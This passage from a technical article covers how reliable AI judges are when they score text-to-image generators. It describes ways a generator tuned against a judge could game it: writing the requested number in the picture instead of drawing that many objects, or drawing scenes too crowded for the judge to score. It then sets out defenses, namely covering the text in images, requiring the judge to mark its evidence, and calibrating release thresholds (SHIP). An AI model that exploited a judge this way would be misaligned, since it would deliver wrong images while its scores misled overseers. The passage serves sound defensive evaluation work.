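A check for contradictions would flag the 4.4% of images where the judge accepted no number or several, but it would miss the 5.2% where the judge consistently chose a single wrong number. It would therefore find slightly under half of the failures. These images came from a generator that had not been trained on this judge. The judge's success rate also varied by object, from 100% for chairs to 63% for dresser drawer fronts.

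Training could make the consistent errors more common. If "six" is written below eight turtles and the judge relies on the writing, it may accept six and reject every other number, including eight. Rewording a question helps more when the new version has to be answered from a different part of the picture, as with the questions about the hands of the clock.

#### Covering text

To test whether the judge passes images because the answer is written in them, a developer can find the text in accepted images with optical character recognition, cover it with the surrounding colour, and ask the judge the same question again. As a control, the developer can cover a patch of the same size elsewhere in each image. If the judge rejects far more images with the text covered than with the other patch covered, it was relying on the text. Repeating the test on images from both generators shows whether the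 tuned one produces more images that pass this way.

People still need to check some of the images that change from pass to fail once their text is covered, since an image can be correct even if the judge needed the written word to accept it. Covering the numerals on a clock may also make its hands harder to read. The test should not cover text that the prompt asks for. OCR may miss badly formed text such as "sixx ttutttas".

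A developer can run the reverse test before any training. They take images with the wrong number of animals, write the requested number on them, and count how many of the judge's rejections turn into passes. This measures how vulnerable the judge is to the exploit, much as SCAM used sticky notes to test vulnerability to written object names. It doesn't show whether the generator will find the exploit.

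#### Requiring visual evidence

*GenOlympiad* makes the judge support its answers to most hard questions with marks on the picture. To count blue caps, the method draws a box around each one. To check that a compass needle points towards the sun, it extends the needle's line and outlines the sun. A vision-language model checks whether each mark is in the right place, and the method tries again if it is not. A fixed program then counts the boxes or tests whether the line meets the outline, so the model never decides the final answer by itself.

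Using evidence raised the judge's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5% on 117 difficult questions, or from 80 matching answers to 107. The images came from generators that had not been tuned against this judge, so the gain may be different on tuned images.

For a counting prompt, requiring a box around each object helps when an image shows the written number instead of the right number of objects, because the word "six" does not supply six boxes with a turtle in each. Boxes protect less against merged objects, such as the person with a bear's head, because a model that sees both a person and a bear may also approve a box around each. The box count can also be wrong when objects overlap heavily.

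If the method can't place its marks after several attempts, *GenOlympiad* withholds the task instead of scoring it. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it can make the judge look more accurate because the unscored images are often the hardest to judge. In training, if unscored images carry no penalty, the generator may also learn to exploit this by drawing objects too crowded or unclear to mark. Counting unscored images as failures would remove that incentive but would also fail some correct images. *GenOlympiad* reports how often marking fails for each generator, and a rise in that rate after tuning would itself be a warning sign.

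### Calibrating on the images that users receive

Having people label a random sample of the tuned generator's images shows how tuning has changed the judge's accuracy. If the same judge then selects which of the generator's images users receive, people should label the selected images as well, because they are not a random sample.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why a large random sample may say little about selection. Let c(u) be the chance that an image is correct when its score ranks at position u for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Without ties, the chance that best-of-N keeps a correct image is the average of c(u) with weight

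N × u^(N − 1)

With N = 16, half of this weight falls on the top 4% of scores. With N = 256, half falls on the top 0.3%, or about two images in a random sample of 605. Labelling extra images from the top of the ranking is therefore a better use of effort. Gui and colleagues tested their method on tasks other than images and found that the top scores rarely failed in this way. All the failures were in code generation.

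Yin and colleagues use labelled outputs to decide when a system should release an image and when it should return nothing. Their method, SHIP, runs the complete procedure on a set of prompts kept for this purpose, including every extra attempt and the rule for stopping. A held-out judge gives each released image a loss between 0 and 1. For each possible threshold, the method computes an upper limit on the average loss:

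upper limit = observed average loss + √(log(k/δ) / (2n))

n is the number of released images, k is the number of thresholds considered, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. SHIP picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is below the target.

In the certified version of the experiment, the target was 0.30, δ was 10%, and k was 201. If the system releases 175 images, the term added for uncertainty is 0.147, so the observed loss must be 0.153 or lower. The guarantee is that the average loss on future released images will be at most 0.30, with at least 90% probability.

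The guarantee requires four conditions:

- The calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send.
- The developer lists the thresholds before looking at the results.
- The loss has fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.
- The calibration run reproduces the deployed procedure exactly.

Tuning the generator breaks the last condition, so a threshold set before tuning no longer has a guarantee. The developer has to recalibrate the threshold with the tuned generator.

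Yin and colleagues divided their prompts into calibration and test sets in 200 ways. The certified version never exceeded the target. Its average loss was 0.148, and it released an image for 39% of the prompts. The divisions all used the same images, so they are weaker evidence than 200 fresh runs would be.

The looser version, which does not correct for trying many thresholds, exceeded the target in 2 of the 200 divisions. This version also produced the loss of 0.162 in the main experiment and the images for the human check. Compared with a threshold set by pooling all candidates, it reduced the share of released images with at least one failed or uncertain requirement from 38% to 28%, but it released an image for only 44% of prompts instead of 57%.

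As that 28% illustrates, the guarantee covers the score of the held-out judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. If tuning leads to errors that this judge also accepts, the measured loss stays low and the guarantee still holds, but users receive wrong images. Calibrating on human labels would remove this weakness, but it would be demanding. With ten thresholds and 400 labelled releases, the added term is 7.6 points, so guaranteeing at most 10% wrong images would require an observed rate of wrong images of about 2.4%.

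A system can also meet its guarantee while releasing very little. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) calibrated checkers of written reasoning on the answers that best-of-N had selected. The guarantee held for every N, but at N = 32 the system accepted at most one answer in 200 on average in three of the four main settings. The small calibration sets, of 74 and 122 problems, account for some of this low acceptance rate. For a tuned image generator, a sharp fall in the share of prompts that receive an image would suggest that the judge no longer separates correct from wrong images well enough to be useful, although harder prompts or a smaller calibration set could also cause it.
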